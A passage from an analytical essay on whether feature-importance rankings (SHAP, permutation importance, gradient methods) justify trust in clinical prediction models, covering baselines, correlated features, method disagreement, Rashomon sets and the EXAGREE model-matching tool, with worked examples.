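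Testing takes time, though, and feature rankings can sometimes reveal a problem sooner. Suppose a model raises its estimate of a patient's risk mainly because someone ordered a lactate test. Doctors at the original hospital ordered the test when they were worried, but a second hospital orders it for everyone on admission. Staff who saw how much the model relied on the order could predict the failure before using the model on any patients. Monitoring would reveal the problem only after enough patients had been through the system. That might take weeks for a model that predicts deterioration within eight hours, but it would take years for one that predicts death within five years.

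Monitoring can also mislead. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents a deterioration, the records show a false alarm, so a useful model can look as if it is getting worse.

Cinà and colleagues therefore call the choice between testing and explanation a false one. They want thorough evaluation by default and suggest using explanations to discard clinically implausible models before an expensive trial. This is a sensible use of rankings when a trial is costly and a replacement model is easy to find. But rankings can help decide which models to test or reject without being a reason to trust an untested model.

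Blackman and Veerapen reach a similar middle position. They find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against every tool that clinicians cannot explain. They object that many arguments for explainability equate using such a tool with deferring to it, when a clinician can weigh its output alongside other evidence.

### Whether expert disagreement supports this view

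Expert disagreement over features is a reason not to judge a model by whether experts recognise what it relies on, but it does not show that testing is enough. Testing does have the advantage that experts can do it without settling their disagreement. The nurse and the doctor can both check how many of the flagged patients deteriorated, even if they still disagree about age and lactate.

They can do this only if they agree on what counts as a correct prediction, and they may dispute that too. *To explain or not to explain?* notes that in some cases there may be no ground truth on which all clinicians agree. Sepsis is an example. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if signs of organ failure appeared around the time of a suspected infection, and counted an infection as suspected if clinicians had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. The record of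 sepsis cases they used to test the model therefore depends partly on what clinicians suspected. The same model could get different results at two hospitals with similar patients if their doctors order cultures at different points.

Experts can also agree that a prediction is accurate but disagree about what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe a model that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because the drugs have side effects. Durán and Jongsma therefore hold that reliability justifies believing a result but is not enough to justify acting on it. The same disagreement affects testing, because someone has to choose the risk level that triggers an alert, and a doctor who fears missed cases will want a lower one than a doctor who fears unnecessary treatment.

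Finally, testing cannot settle a choice between models that perform equally well. If two deterioration models were as close in accuracy as the eight in the pneumonia project, but one relied more on age and the other more on lactate, the nurse and the doctor could see the same test results and still disagree about which model to use.

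## The view that a ranking is right or wrong only for a stated question

The nurse and the doctor may partly be misunderstanding each other. The doctor objected to age because nearly everyone on the ward is old, so age does little to set this woman apart from the other patients. The nurse may have been comparing her with adults in general, and in that comparison being 81 counts for a lot. Both would then be right, because they would be answering different questions.

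Some researchers think this problem affects importance rankings in general. On their view, "age is important" is incomplete until someone says what it is important for, compared with whom, and what the listener will do with the answer. Nobody can say whether a ranking is right or wrong without those details. On the mathematical side, Sarpong and Commey say there is no assumption-free way to score features. If they are right, a ranking can justify trust only when the user knows which question it answers and that question is relevant to the decision.

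### One patient, several correct rankings

Suppose a model calculates a deterioration score from age in years and lactate in millimoles per litre:

$$\text{score}=0.1\times\text{age}+2\times\text{lactate}$$

Across the hospital, the average age is 65 and the average lactate is 1.5. The standard deviations, which measure how widely patients vary around those averages, are 15 and 0.5. The patient is 80 and has a lactate of 2.5. Which feature matters more?

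| Question | Age | Lactate | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does one more unit add to the score? | 0.1 | 2 | Lactate |
| How much does one more standard deviation add? | 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | Age |
| How much does the feature add, compared with the average patient? | 0.1 × (80 − 65) = 1.5 | 2 × (2.5 − 1.5) = 2.0 | Lactate |
| How much does it add, compared with a healthy 40-year-old whose lactate is 1.0? | 0.1 × (80 − 40) = 4.0 | 2 × (2.5 − 1.0) = 3.0 | Age |
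| How much would the score fall if staff could return the feature to average? | Staff cannot change it | 2.0 | Lactate |

All these answers are correct. The per-unit answer depends on the units, as any raw coefficient does. With lactate in milligrams per decilitre and age in decades, the same model would have coefficients of 0.22 for lactate and 1 for age, so age would rank first. Measuring each feature in standard deviations removes the units, and suits someone who wants to know which feature does more to separate high scores from low ones across the hospital.

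The comparisons with the average patient and with the healthy 40-year-old differ only in the baseline. Age leads whenever

$$0.1\,(80-\text{baseline age})>2\,(2.5-\text{baseline lactate})$$

With a baseline lactate of 1.5, age ranks first for any baseline age below 60. The hospital's average age of 65 is not far above that. If the software took its baseline from a hospital whose patients had the same average lactate but an average age of 55, it would rank age first for the same patient with the same model. On a ward where the average age is 79, age would add only 0.1, which is the doctor's point.

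The last row needs more careful reading because it concerns the model's score, not the patient's health. Lactate is a sign of an underlying problem, so a treatment that lowered it without correcting the cause would reduce the score by 2.0 but might leave her in as much danger as before.

Even a single score can be misread in several ways. Suppose a patient's chart shows "age: +1.5", measured against the average patient. This means the model's score is 1.5 points higher than it would be if she were 65 and had the same lactate. A nurse might instead read it as the effect of each extra year, which is 0.1, or as a sign that the patient's age has made her sicker, which the model can't establish. The nurse might also conclude that age matters less than lactate in deterioration generally. Sarpong and Commey say that mistakes like these have appeared in published applied papers.

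Baselines matter even more when features interact. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. A similar case is two drugs that cause bleeding only in combination. If the baseline is a patient who takes neither drug, each drug gets half the credit for the risk, and someone reviewing the whole prescription might prefer this comparison. A pharmacist deciding whether to add the second drug needs a baseline patient who already takes the first, in which case the second drug gets all the credit.

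### What it means for a feature to be unknown

The formula for SHAP values uses the prediction "when only the features in *S* are known". But most models can't run with a feature missing, so the method has to fill in values for the unknown ones, which it can do in two main ways.

Independent replacement draws the unknown values from the whole population, regardless of the known values. Conditional expectation draws them from people who share the known values. The two methods give the same scores when the features are unrelated, but not when the features are correlated.

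Take a model with two features on offer, waist circumference (*x*₁) and body mass index (*x*₂), both standardised so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The model uses only the first, and its output is simply *x*₁. A person scores 1 on both, and the correlation between the features is 0.8. The expected output is then:

| What is known | Independent replacement | Conditional expectation |
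|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 |
| Waist only | 1 | 1 |
| Body mass index only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both features | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. Under independent replacement, someone who knows the person's body mass index still fills in the population's average waist, 0. Under conditional expectation, they fill in the average waist of people with that body mass index, which is 0.8 if the two features follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve).

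A SHAP value averages what a feature adds over both possible orders. Independent replacement gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12[(1-0)+(1-0)]=1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12[(0-0)+(1-1)]=0$$

and conditional expectation gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12[(1-0)+(1-0.8)]=0.6,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12[(0.8-0)+(1-1)]=0.4$$

More generally, if the two features have correlation ρ, the one the model uses gets 1 − ρ/2 of the credit and the other gets ρ/2. As ρ approaches 1, the credit approaches an even split, even though the model uses only one of the features.

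A user can't tell from the name "SHAP" which version produced a chart. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but approximated them in practice with independent replacement. Sarpong and Commey add that the standard SHAP algorithm for tree-based models supports both. They conclude that a feature's reported Shapley value is not fully specified unless the report also states how the method filled in the unknown features.

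Supporters of independent replacement point out that the model never uses body mass index. Changing it would not alter the output for anybody, so a score of 0.4 seems to credit it with an effect it doesn't have. They formalize this as the dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the output.

The argument for conditional expectation is that independent replacement produces descriptions of people who could not exist, such as someone with a very large waist and a very low body mass index. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this with a scatter plot of two correlated features. Many of the combinations that independent replacement produces lie well outside the model's training data, so the model has to extrapolate.

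In the waist example this does no harm, because a straight line extrapolates predictably. But in a complicated model, the scores may partly reflect how the model treats impossible patients. A dishonest developer can exploit this. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues showing that a model can discriminate against real people but not in the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP use, so that its explanations don't reveal the discrimination. Conditional expectation also has a practical drawback, because it requires estimating how all the features depend on one another, which is hard to do well.

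### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues, who include both of SHAP's inventors, argue that neither independent replacement nor conditional expectation is better in general. They describe the first as "true to the model" and the second as "true to the data".

Their first example closely resembles the waist calculation. They trained a linear model on a national health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index scored zero with independent replacement, but with conditional expectation it received some of the credit, and the other features' scores were relatively lower.

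This could help someone check a model for bias. Suppose a lender removes ethnicity from its model but keeps postcode, which is correlated with it. One auditor uses independent replacement and reports that ethnicity contributes nothing, while another uses conditional expectation and reports that it contributes a lot. The first result shows that the model does not use ethnicity as an input, and the second shows that its predictions still carry information about ethnicity. A regulator would probably want to know both. Chen and colleagues note that a simple check for correlations could also reveal a proxy like postcode.

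They then tested each version on a task. In one test, they trained a model on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and changed up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from independent replacement.

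That result was close to guaranteed. The model was linear on the log-odds scale the researchers measured, so a feature's independent-replacement score equals the change in log-odds from setting that feature to its average. Chen and colleagues more or less say so. The test shows that this version answers the question "which single change to the inputs would move the output most?", but not that loan applicants should be asking it.

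Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021) object to the test on those grounds in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*. Applicants can rarely change one feature and leave the rest alone. Paying off a loan, for example, may change someone's debt, savings and number of open accounts. They think Chen and colleagues chose a setting poorly suited to independent replacement, and that the choice reflects a habit of studying models apart from the people they affect.

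The objection is good, but it does not favour conditional expectation either. If the person in the waist example loses weight, both measurements will probably fall, and the output will fall by however much the waist shrinks. Neither 0 nor 0.4 estimates that drop. Correlations describe which features tend to occur together in a population, but an applicant who wants advice needs to know what would happen if she changed something. For an applicant who only wants to know which inputs counted against her in the bank's formula, independent replacement is still the right choice.

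For the other task, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated each patient's response to a drug by adding noise to the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes, so they knew which genes mattered. They trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Rankings based on conditional expectation recovered more of the 40 genes at every position in the list than rankings based on independent replacement. When the lasso dropped a gene that mattered and kept one correlated with it, independent replacement gave the dropped gene a score of zero, while conditional expectation still gave it a nonzero score.

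A biologist looking for genes to test in the laboratory would therefore prefer conditional expectation. But it also assigns importance to genes that are only correlated with the ones that matter, so the ranking lists candidates rather than causes. Chen and colleagues also found that they could keep independent replacement and get a similar benefit by switching from the lasso to an elastic net, which itself spreads weight among correlated genes.

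### Why explanation methods disagree

This view changes how to read Krishna and colleagues' study of disagreement between methods. In their interviews, 22 of the 25 data scientists said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 called the set of top features the most critical information they relied on. Eighteen also paid close attention to the order of those features, 19 to the direction of their effects, and 16 to the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score.

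In the final version of their study, published in 2024, Krishna and colleagues found that 14 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants when explaining the neural network that predicts risk of reoffending. Agreement was worse for a model that classifies news articles. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words appeared in the same position on both lists. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, but two other methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

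Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with a model's complexity because complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods go wrong in different ways. That may be part of the explanation, but they also found a pattern that could arise even if no method were wrong. Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly with each other, as did Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients, while agreement between the two pairs was consistently weaker.

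The deterioration score shows how methods can rank features differently even when the model has only two features and a one-line formula. Vanilla Gradient measures how steeply the output rises with each feature, and SmoothGrad averages that slope over slightly altered copies of the case. Both would give 0.1 for age and 2 for lactate, so lactate ranks first. Gradient times Input multiplies each slope by the patient's own value, which gives 8 for age and 5 for lactate, so age ranks first. Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes along a path from the baseline to the patient and, if the baseline is zero, also gives 8 and 5. The arithmetic is correct, although a baseline of zero amounts to comparing the patient with a newborn who has no lactate in her blood, which makes little sense for this ward.

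Sarpong and Commey conclude that methods which compute different quantities should not be expected to agree. A disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share assumptions. To judge whether a conflict is real, they recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing baselines and the treatment of unknown features, and then measuring how much of the difference comes from approximation. A method that ranks features in a different order each time it runs with the same settings has a genuine fault.

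They also propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report feature scores. In the first items, researchers state the model and the exact output they are explaining, what counts as a feature and how the display transforms the scores, and the baseline. The checklist would help readers of research papers, but it would help a nurse looking at an alert much less unless the developer puts some of the same information on the screen.

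A comparison of models for predicting blood clots shows the problem with changing several things at once. In *Comparison of machine learning methods for prediction of venous thromboembolism*, Ko, French and colleagues (2026) trained models on records of 132,330 hospital stays at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and tested them on 62,546 later stays. Every model could use the same 82 features. The AUCs were all between 0.886 and 0.900.

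The researchers listed the ten most important features for three of the models. Logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, shared nine features and had the same top five in the same order, starting with whether the patient had a central line (a tube into a large vein). A random forest shared seven features with each of them, but its list left out the central line and included oxygen saturation, temperature and chloride.

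Ko and colleagues acknowledge that the random forest's list may look different because each software package used its own importance measure. The list alone therefore doesn't show that the random forest relies on different features. One common measure for random forests tends to favour features with many possible values, such as temperature, over yes-or-no features such as a central line. If the package used that measure, the model may rely on central lines more than its list suggests. But the random forest probably does differ from the other models in some way, because its predictions were also less closely correlated with theirs.

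To separate the two explanations, someone would have to apply one measure to all three models, and several measures to one model. Any differences that remained under a single measure would come from the models, which can differ in this way even when their accuracy is similar. Ko and colleagues say that a clinician might question why chloride would predict blood clots. A hospital that rejected the random forest for this reason might be rejecting it because of a peculiarity of the measure.

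### Values built into the methods

If several questions have correct answers, someone has to choose which one the software will answer. Hancox-Li and Kumar argue that the inventors of importance methods have often made this choice without acknowledging it. They draw on feminist epistemology, a branch of philosophy that studies how people's social position affects what they know and what they count as knowledge.

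Hancox-Li and Kumar mainly criticize the practice of listing "desirable" properties and then proving that a method satisfies them. They ask to whom the properties are desirable, and for what purpose. SHAP's supporters often point out that Shapley values are the only ones that meet a certain set of axioms, but this recommends SHAP strongly only to someone who wants all of those axioms. Hancox-Li and Kumar note that even in game theory, some mathematicians doubted the axioms, calling them "mathematically convenient" and "not so innocent".

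One of these axioms requires the contributions to add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, which hides interactions. In the earlier example of an alert based on respiratory rate and blood pressure, 20 of the 35 percentage points came from the combination of the two signs, and SHAP split those 20 evenly between them. A doctor reading the chart would not learn that the danger came mostly from having both signs together, which may be the most useful information the model can provide.

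Hancox-Li and Kumar argue that requiring importance scores to add up trades detail for simplicity, and that whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the user. They cite one user study in which SHAP did little to help data scientists spot obvious problems in their data, and another in which its explanations matched human intuition well. So a method could work well for presenting a model to customers but poorly for finding the model's faults.

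Hancox-Li and Kumar recommend testing explanations on real tasks with the people who will use them, and giving people affected by automated decisions, especially those with little power, a larger part in the design. They offer no trial in which an explanation designed this way led to better decisions, so the proposals are plausible but preliminary. But the argument about axioms does not depend on the proposals, or even on feminist philosophy, since a reader who cares only about accuracy can accept that "desirable" means desirable for some purpose.

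The philosophers Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson reach a similar position from the theory of explanation. In *Explanatory pragmatism* (2022), they treat explaining as an act of communication. Roughly, a medical AI system is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give those people the information they need to draw the inferences their purposes require. The same system may therefore be explainable to its developer but not to a nurse.

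On a pragmatist view, the score "age: +1.5" is correct for its question but fails as an explanation to the nurse if it leads her to think that each year adds 1.5 points. A developer therefore has to find out what users infer from a chart as well as check the numbers behind it.

### Whether users know which question a chart answers

One objection is that hardly anyone who looks at an importance chart knows its baseline, let alone how the method filled in unknown features. If a ranking can justify trust only for people who know these things, it will seldom justify trust.

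The evidence mostly supports the objection. Hancox-Li and Kumar report research in which many data scientists trusted the charts from SHAP and similar tools but could not describe what the charts showed. Krishna and colleagues asked 25 people with data science experience, 12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews, to compare pairs of conflicting explanations for defendants' risk scores. The researchers had chosen pairs that disagreed strongly, and in 68% of responses participants said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Participants who saw any disagreement then chose the explanation they would rely on or answered "it depends".

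They chose the version of SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient times Input in only 7%. A third of the reasons they gave were that one method was inherently better, for instance because of its theory or because it was newer. Another 32% were that one explanation matched their intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit data in tables. None of these reasons concerns what the explanation was for. Intuition is an especially poor guide, since people who rely on it choose the more plausible explanation, whether or not it is faithful.

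Participants also described their own work. Fourteen said that they ran into such disagreements. Seven of them resolved these by personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, and five had no clear way of resolving them. Only two proposed measuring something, such as how faithful each explanation was. (The study's headline figure, that 86% used ad hoc rules or were unsure what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 people and not to all 25 participants.)

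The misunderstanding seems to be about rankings. Nearly all the data scientists interviewed knew that they could not compare raw scores from different methods, yet they still expected the rankings to match. One complained that explanations "should agree on what are the most important features". But a change of question can reverse a ranking as easily as it changes the numbers, as the deterioration score shows. The data scientists worked with such methods, and there is little reason to expect clinicians to understand them better.

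This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base trust on the charts hospitals have now. The claim that rankings depend on questions still holds and, if anything, matters more, because a user who doesn't know the baseline will supply their own, as the nurse and the doctor may have done.

Developers could put the question on the screen. The alert might read, "Compared with the average patient on this ward, these features raise her score most." That takes one line of text and would clear up the misunderstanding about age. Independent replacement is harder to explain in a line, and most clinicians would not want to read about it, so the developer has to choose for them after finding out what they will use the ranking for. Hancox-Li and Kumar would go further and design charts that discourage the obvious reading when it is misleading, for example by showing the scores of strongly correlated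 features as less certain. Developers would need to test either remedy on users, because people may ignore a label.

### Choosing a question and answering it

Another worry is that the view makes importance a matter of opinion. A company whose software produced an absurd ranking could always say that the ranking was meant for a different question.

The reply is that people can choose the question but not its answer. If someone asks how much lactate adds to this patient's score compared with the hospital's average patient, the answer is 2.0, and a chart that shows 1.0 is wrong whatever its reader believes about lactate. The same applies to correlated features. A person may prefer either 0 or 0.4 as the score for body mass index, but they can't defend 0.4 after choosing independent replacement. The company's excuse fails if the company has to state its question before calculating the ranking,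 which is a good reason to ask for the baseline and the method in writing. Hancox-Li and Kumar also reject complete relativism. They hold that all knowledge comes from some perspective, but that some views are less false than others.

People can have good reasons to ask different questions, so the choice of question isn't arbitrary either. A nurse deciding which of 30 patients to check first needs to know what sets this woman apart from the others, so the sensible baseline is the ward rather than a healthy 40-year-old. A doctor looking for something to treat needs features that treatment can change, along with medical knowledge of what changing them would do. Clinicians may even weigh the same features differently when the question changes. An alert with room for only one list can't answer all these questions equally well.

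Stating the question will therefore resolve some disagreements about importance but not others. Suppose the nurse and the doctor agree to compare the patient with the rest of the ward, and accept that lactate ranks first on this baseline. The doctor may still think lactate's coefficient in the model should be 3 instead of 2. His objection is then to the model itself, and changing the baseline won't resolve it.

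## The view that a model can be chosen to match its experts

A doctor who thinks lactate's coefficient should be 3 instead of 2 is asking for a different model, and the developer may be able to supply one. Often, many models predict about equally well from the same data, and one of them may weigh lactate much as he does. On this view, the developer should look for that model and give it to him. The hospital loses little accuracy, and the doctor gets a ranking he can accept without anyone misreporting how the model works.

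Whether this is possible depends on how many good models there are and how much they differ.

### The set of good models

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, by Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici, defines the set precisely. A developer first chooses a class of models, such as all linear models, and a reference model to set the standard of accuracy. The reference might be a flowchart that an emergency department already uses. The Rashomon set then contains every model in the class whose expected error is at most a small margin, ε, above the reference model's:

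$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ \mathbb{E}\,L(f,Z)\le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\text{ref}},Z)+\epsilon\}$$

Here *F* is the class of models, *Z* is a randomly drawn case with its features and outcome, and *L* is the loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter.

Fisher and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a feature with permutation importance, expressed as the loss after scrambling the feature divided by the loss before. A reliance of 1 means that scrambling makes no difference, and 2 means that it doubles the loss. The lowest and highest values among the models in the Rashomon set give the feature's range of importance. If the top of the range is low, no good model relies much on the feature, and a developer can drop it with little increase in loss. If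 the bottom is high, every good model relies heavily on it.

They tried this on COMPAS, a proprietary score of the kind American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. They couldn't inspect its formula, so they studied models that predict the score from the records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among models within a margin of about 10% of the loss, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, while reliance on age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61.

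The ranges don't overlap, so in this sample every good model in the class relies more on age, priors and the charge than on race and sex. The order is less certain for other defendants, because the 95% confidence intervals (1.00 to 1.73 and 1.62 to 3.96) overlap.

### Why opposite weightings can predict alike

Ranges of importance tend to be wide when features carry overlapping information. Take urea and creatinine, two blood tests of kidney function, and suppose they have a correlation of ρ. One kidney specialist gives most weight to urea and another to creatinine. With both tests standardised, their scores are

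$$A=0.8\,x_1+0.2\,x_2,\qquad B=0.2\,x_1+0.8\,x_2$$

Each score has a variance of 0.8² + 0.2² + 2(0.8)(0.2)ρ, which is 0.68 + 0.32ρ. Their covariance is 2(0.8)(0.2) + (0.8² + 0.2²)ρ, which is 0.32 + 0.68ρ. The correlation between the two scores is therefore

$$\operatorname{corr}(A,B)=\frac{0.32+0.68\rho}{0.68+0.32\rho}$$

If the tests correlate at 0.8, the correlation between the two specialists' scores is 0.864/0.936, or about 0.92. The specialists rank the tests in opposite order, yet their scores put patients in nearly the same order. If the tests are uncorrelated, the correlation between the scores falls to 0.32/0.68, or about 0.47, and the scores often order patients differently.

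Similar scores don't guarantee accurate ones, so the outcome has to come in too. Suppose each test alone correlates at 0.5 with some standardised measure of how ill the patient becomes. Score A then correlates with the outcome at 0.5 divided by its own standard deviation, and so does score B. A suitably rescaled score has a mean squared error of one minus the square of that correlation:

| Weights on urea and creatinine | Error if the tests correlate at 0.8 | Error if they are uncorrelated |
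|---|---|---|
| Equal (the best possible here) | 0.722 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 and 0.2, or the reverse | 0.733 (1.5% worse) | 0.632 (26% worse) |
| One test only | 0.750 (3.8% worse) | 0.750 (50% worse) |

With a margin of 5% and correlated tests, the Rashomon set includes both specialists' models and a model that ignores one test. Reliance on urea ranges from 1.00 to at least 1.67. With uncorrelated tests, the same margin excludes all of these models except the one with equal weights.

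A developer can most easily satisfy opposed experts when they disagree about features that are near-duplicates. The nurse and the doctor disagree about age and lactate. If those two features are only weakly related and both predict deterioration well, the developer will find it much harder to satisfy them both.

Fisher and colleagues suggest a way to check for duplication. Their example is a model that predicts promotion from age and wealth, which tend to rise together. An analyst scrambles wealth only among people of the same age, rather than across everyone, to measure how much the model relies on information that only wealth provides. The resulting range usually lies closer to 1.

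Even when two inputs are near-duplicates, the choice of model matters for some patients. A patient whose urea is two standard deviations above average and whose creatinine is one above scores 1.8 on A and 1.2 on B. If the alarm sounds at 1.5, only A raises it. Fisher and colleagues note that their method can also bound the range of risks that good models assign to a particular patient, which would be more useful to a doctor here than a range of importance.

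### How well crude weights predict

Psychologists knew long before explainable AI that many different weights can work. The main evidence is in Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). An "improper" model is a weighted sum whose weights come from something other than statistical fitting, such as intuition, a rule that they all be equal, or chance. Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, drew random weights 10,000 times for each of several prediction problems. They fixed only the direction of each feature's effect. The table gives correlations with the true outcome for three of the problems:

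| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, 90 graduate students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, 111 graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did at least as well as the average judge, and for the two groups of students equal weights beat fitted ones. This is because accuracy hardly changes as the weights vary near their best values, which decision theorists call a flat maximum. Even when *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* correlate at 0.80.

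Fitted weights also need a lot of data. Dawes says they beat equal weights on new cases only with at least 15 or 20 cases per feature. *Can we Agree?* (2023) proposes the related hypothesis that the explanations of different good models converge once the sample is large enough. If so, more patients would reduce the room to choose between models when it comes from a small sample, but not when it comes from near-duplicate features. The errors in the urea example are exact, so more patients wouldn't change them.

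Dawes's results give only limited support for choosing a model to suit an expert. His random weights always had the right sign, but a developer who accepts an expert's mistaken view of a feature's direction may give that feature the wrong sign. Even when the signs are right, changing the weights can make predictions noticeably worse. For the psychiatric patients, fitted weights explained about 21% of the variation in diagnosis, while equal weights explained about 12%.

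The results also raise doubts about using an expert's ranking as the target. In a study by Hillel Einhorn that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the coded features did predict survival. Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. If he is right, a developer should ask experts which features to include and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and give less weight to how they rank them.

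### How EXAGREE searches for a match

Li and colleagues automate the search for a model that suits a "stakeholder", their term for anyone who uses the explanation. Their program, EXAGREE, starts from a trained model:

1. It samples the Rashomon set by putting a "mask", an extra layer that alters the inputs, in front of the trained model. Each mask that raises the loss by no more than 5% counts as another good model.
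2. It maps each model to its permutation importance scores. A small neural network learns to predict these scores from the mask, which makes the search much faster.
3. It replaces sorting with a smooth approximation. A true ranking changes only when one feature overtakes another, so small adjustments to a mask usually give the program no sign of whether it is getting closer.
4. It adjusts 50 masks at once to bring their rankings closer to the stakeholder's, and drops any mask that breaks the accuracy limit. It then recalculates the survivors' actual importance scores.

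A stakeholder can supply a ranking directly or describe it in ordinary language for a language model to convert. In the demonstration, agreement rises from 0.49 to 0.52 after a user asks for a better match.

Li and colleagues call the quantity they want to raise stakeholder-machine agreement. It is the rank correlation between the stakeholder's preferred ranking and the model's true one:

$$A_{\text{SMA}}=r_s(\text{stakeholder's ranking},\ \text{model's true ranking})$$

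The deterioration model ranks respiratory rate, blood pressure, age and lactate in the same order as the nurse, so its agreement with her is 1. Its agreement with the doctor is 0.8.

A display can be both perfectly faithful and perfectly plausible only if the model's agreement with the stakeholder is 1. The size of the conflict can be calculated by treating a rank correlation as the cosine of the angle between two rankings. If the model's ranking and the stakeholder's are uncorrelated, they are 90 degrees apart. Any display is then at least 45 degrees from one of them, so its faithfulness and plausibility can't both exceed about 0.71.

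With a fixed model, a developer must either disappoint the doctor or mislead him. The best argument for EXAGREE is that it changes the model instead.

Li and colleagues also prove that no model in the Rashomon set can produce certain rankings. Suppose that across the whole set, age's importance score never exceeds 0.03 and lactate's never falls below 0.05. Then no model in the set ranks age above lactate, and a stakeholder who expects that order can get it only by giving up more accuracy. In such cases, EXAGREE searches for the closest available ranking.

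The ranking that correlates best with a stakeholder's may still differ from it in the places that matter to the stakeholder. If a doctor ranks five features 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the rankings 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 both correlate with the doctor's at 0.8, but only the first keeps the doctor's top feature at the top.

### What the experiments measured

The paper reports that EXAGREE raised agreement by up to 0.43 for a neural network and up to 0.51 for logistic regression. Of the six datasets tested, both maximums come from one, Give Me Some Credit. For logistic regression, the entries in the results table give a gain of about 0.45 rather than 0.51. The gains are measured against the average of several baselines, including a random ranking whose agreement of −0.24 on this dataset pulled the average down.

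A fairer comparison keeps the explanation method the same and changes only the model. The table shows agreement with the stakeholder's ranking before and after EXAGREE replaced the original model, using permutation importance throughout:

| Dataset | Neural network, before | After | Logistic regression, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Synthetic data | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
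| COMPAS | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| German credit | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| HELOC (home-equity loans) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The gains range from 0.00 to 0.19, and seven of the twelve are 0.03 or less. One would expect small gains if the Rashomon set limits the choice of model, but they also mean that changing the model often does little for the stakeholder.

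No human stakeholder took part. In the tests in the table, the preferred ranking came from the coefficients of a logistic regression, and in a further test the preferred rankings were random. One of these random rankings had a correlation of 0.79 with the regression's ranking on COMPAS, which has only seven features, so a high correlation there proves little. None of the six datasets is medical. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs testing with people. So far, they have shown that a program can move a model's ranking towards a target, but not that experts would trust the resulting model more or use it better.

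Calling the logistic-regression results gains in faithfulness is also misleading. Li and colleagues do so because the stakeholder's ranking in that test is the original model's own ranking. But EXAGREE replaces that model with another. A higher score shows that the new model's ranking is closer to the original model's coefficients, not that the ranking describes the new model more accurately.

The match also holds only for the explanation method used in the search. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) found that the pairs of methods that disagreed most could vary greatly from one model to another. A doctor given a model whose permutation importances match his views may object again when he sees its SHAP chart.

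### Agreement obtained by selection

The main objection to this view is that it is circular. If a developer picks a model because its ranking of inputs matches the doctor's, the doctor learns nothing about the model from the match.

Suppose doctors would find the rankings plausible for 60% of sound models and 30% of unsound ones. If a developer trains a single model and its ranking is plausible, the odds that the model is sound double. But if the developer keeps trying models until one gives a plausible ranking, the doctor will see a plausible ranking whether or not the model is sound, so the odds don't change.

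The matched model also fails the test for warranted trust that Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues proposed: make the model worse and see whether trust falls. If the developer trained on worse data and searched again for a match, the doctor might well see the same reassuring list.

A developer can exploit this. *X Hacking* (2024) describes cherry-picking, from many defensible models, one whose SHAP values support a desired conclusion. The researchers used ordinary software that trains and compares models automatically, and in one example several of the resulting models reversed the direction of the effect SHAP assigned to height. They also found that some features resist this manipulation, and that a search may not find a suitable model in a reasonable time. A lender that wanted postcode to look unimportant could use the same technique to satisfy a regulator, and to an outsider its search would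 look much like EXAGREE's.

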